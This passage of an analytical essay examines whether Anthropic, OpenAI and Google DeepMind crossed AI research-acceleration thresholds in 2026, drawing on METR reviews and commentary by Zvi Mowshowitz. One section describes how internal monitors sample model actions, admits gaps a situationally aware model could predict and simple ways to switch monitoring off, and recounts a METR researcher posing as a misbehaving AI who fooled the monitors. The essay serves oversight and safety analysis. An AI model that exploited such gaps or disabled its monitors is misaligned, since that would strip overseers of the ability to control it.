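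The policy also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to produce even greater acceleration, a condition that Anthropic tightened in July and that Cotra's two-point summary omits. The rest of the essay does argue that this is likely. Better models speed up researchers, who then build better models sooner, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But improvements also get harder to find, so the pace will rise further only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent this, which makes further acceleration plausible.

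Cotra and Anthropic reached the same conclusion within a week of each other for different reasons. Cotra relied mainly on the past year's events, while Anthropic said that its determination did not depend on its observations of current models. If Cotra is right, Anthropic's determination came late, perhaps by months, but if Anthropic is right, it came before the evidence was complete, as an early warning should. METR's estimate is too uncertain to show which is right.

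Cotra's argument is also consistent with METR's view that most researchers leaned against a crossing by July. Cotra was writing about progress up to October, and an acceleration of slightly less than 2 in July could easily have passed 2 by then. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's published estimates were rising in the autumn. Anthropic gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment became public, and about 1.7 in a card for a Claude Haiku model. METR's estimate was 1.9. These figures may not all measure the same thing, and more data can raise an estimate even if the pace hasn't changed.

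### What the determination required

Meeting a threshold is supposed to have consequences. According to thezvi, Anthropic planned to complete four kinds of safeguard by the time its models reached this one:

- ambitious security projects aimed at attackers with the most resources
- complete logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems
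- systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour, which also test whether Anthropic's auditing methods work
- internal testing that finds more ways around Claude's safeguards than all the participants in the company's public bug bounty programmes

In August the second of these safeguards was far from complete. One of Anthropic's monitors checked a 25% sample of the internal exchanges in which a model might take an action with serious effects through the most common coding tools. Anthropic conceded that an AI system that understood its situation well enough could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there were simple ways to switch the monitoring off. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not close to having all four safeguards in place, and that even all four would be inadequate.

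An outside test earlier in the year was slightly more reassuring. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR (2026) says that if Anthropic had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, it would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because a model has to do much of its planning in text that a monitor can read.

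In its 10 November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. The safeguards are plans, and Anthropic promises to grade itself publicly on the related goals in its published safety roadmap but does not treat them as "hard commitments". Its policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company says it cannot commit to following them alone, so it could meet the threshold without having to stop anything.

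### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have declared that AI has doubled the company's pace of progress. OpenAI placed its 2025 models o3 and GPT-5 below its High level. METR did the outside review of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 and concluded before the release that the model did not meet the upper level, Critical. This conclusion was based mainly on OpenAI's own test results and the long-term trend.

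METR's conclusion doesn't settle whether the model had reached the High threshold, which requires only that it help each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. Such an engineer would presumably finish more half-day tasks than OpenAI's agents did in October, but could not work on four at once, as most researchers' agents did. OpenAI's published records don't show which advantage would help researchers more.

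Google DeepMind found in October that its progress was steady and that most code changes still needed a person. These findings suggest that it had reached neither its critical level for acceleration nor the one for automation. But both findings come from the company's own analysis, and its chief gave a different impression weeks later.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have allowed some outside review of related risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the danger of rogue deployments, in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. That danger grows as agents do more of the research, but the report did not assess how fast the research was going. No outsider appears to have examined OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's pace of progress as thoroughly as METR examined Anthropic's. Anthropic might therefore look closer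 to its threshold than its rivals do to theirs partly because it allowed that review. Without it, the public would have known in August only that the acceleration at Anthropic was less than twofold.

### Whether a company can judge itself

Critics argue that a threshold can't bind a company that writes it, decides when it has been met and can rewrite it when a model gets close. They can cite two changes Anthropic made. It dropped the entry-level researcher threshold in the same month that it reported difficulty ruling out that a model had met it. In July it made the acceleration threshold harder to meet, just before a risk report whose central estimate was barely below the threshold. Anthropic had sensible reasons for both changes, but a company under pressure to release a model can usually find some.

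Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a company's promise to respond to a threshold in a certain way is useful only if the company keeps it when it no longer wants to, even if it sincerely believes the current case shouldn't count. Otherwise outsiders learn nothing from the promise that they couldn't have learned by asking the company what it wanted to do. He accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to an approaching event.

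Anthropic also has a large financial interest in the result. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of Anthropic's business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. The threshold therefore measures success at what Anthropic is trying to do. Anthropic's main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in the company's governance. The trust could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

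The case for judgement starts with the fixed acceleration threshold in the March 2025 text, which required about 1,000-fold growth in effective compute within a year. If Anthropic's index had been rising by 15.5 points a year and then sped up by METR's factor of 1.9, it would have risen by about 29 points a year. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, that is only about 90-fold growth, and reaching 1,000-fold would have taken 45 points in a year. By that calculation, Anthropic would not have met its old threshold in November 2026, even though its models were improving about twice as fast as before.

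The old number does not work here because Anthropic had estimated normal growth at 35-fold a year, whereas the index implies about 11-fold. Somebody who preferred the first estimate could say the conversion is wrong, and the old text gave no way to settle the disagreement. Fixed wording would still have required judgement, but about how to measure effective compute, a technical argument that few outsiders could follow.

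Tests with fixed pass marks did no better. Claude Opus 4.5 narrowly passed one, and if Anthropic had treated that mark as binding, it would have declared that it had an automated researcher. Nine months later, its records showed Claude doing none of the company's research fully autonomously. A few false alarms like that could make staff and governments stop taking the thresholds seriously. Anthropic's judgement also led it to declare the threshold met in November, under the stricter July wording and while it was trying to sell shares. That is evidence against the view of critics who expected the company never to reach a conclusion that went against its own interests.

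It is less clear how much the finding should count. It did Anthropic little harm, since it did not trigger a pause. It may even have helped, because investors might like to hear that research is accelerating. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. A crossed threshold also supports that argument. A finding that forced the company to delay a model it badly wanted to release would better test its judgement.

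The best evidence that Anthropic's judgement was informed is that METR, which had access to confidential data, agreed with it about the level of risk in both the February and August reports. METR disagreed about the quality of the evidence in the February report and about how the public version of the August report described the acceleration. This suggests that Anthropic's private judgement was reasonable and that the public accounts of it, which readers without METR's access had to rely on, were weaker.

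The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic has shown that fixed wording can be ambiguous, but this doesn't mean that the company must resolve the ambiguity itself or that doubt should count in its favour. It could let an outside reviewer decide borderline cases. It could also restore its old rule that a company must act as though a threshold has been met unless it can rule that out. When it changes a threshold, it could apply both the old and new wording for a year and publish both results, so that everyone could see whether the change had altered a decision.

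An outside reviewer would also have to work faster than METR did in 2026. METR published its review of the August report sixteen weeks after the report's cut-off date, and five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met. The November determination is harder to review because it depends on a forecast. If Anthropic considers the forecast too sensitive to publish, it could give METR the expected index scores and dates now and let METR publish them after the models are released.
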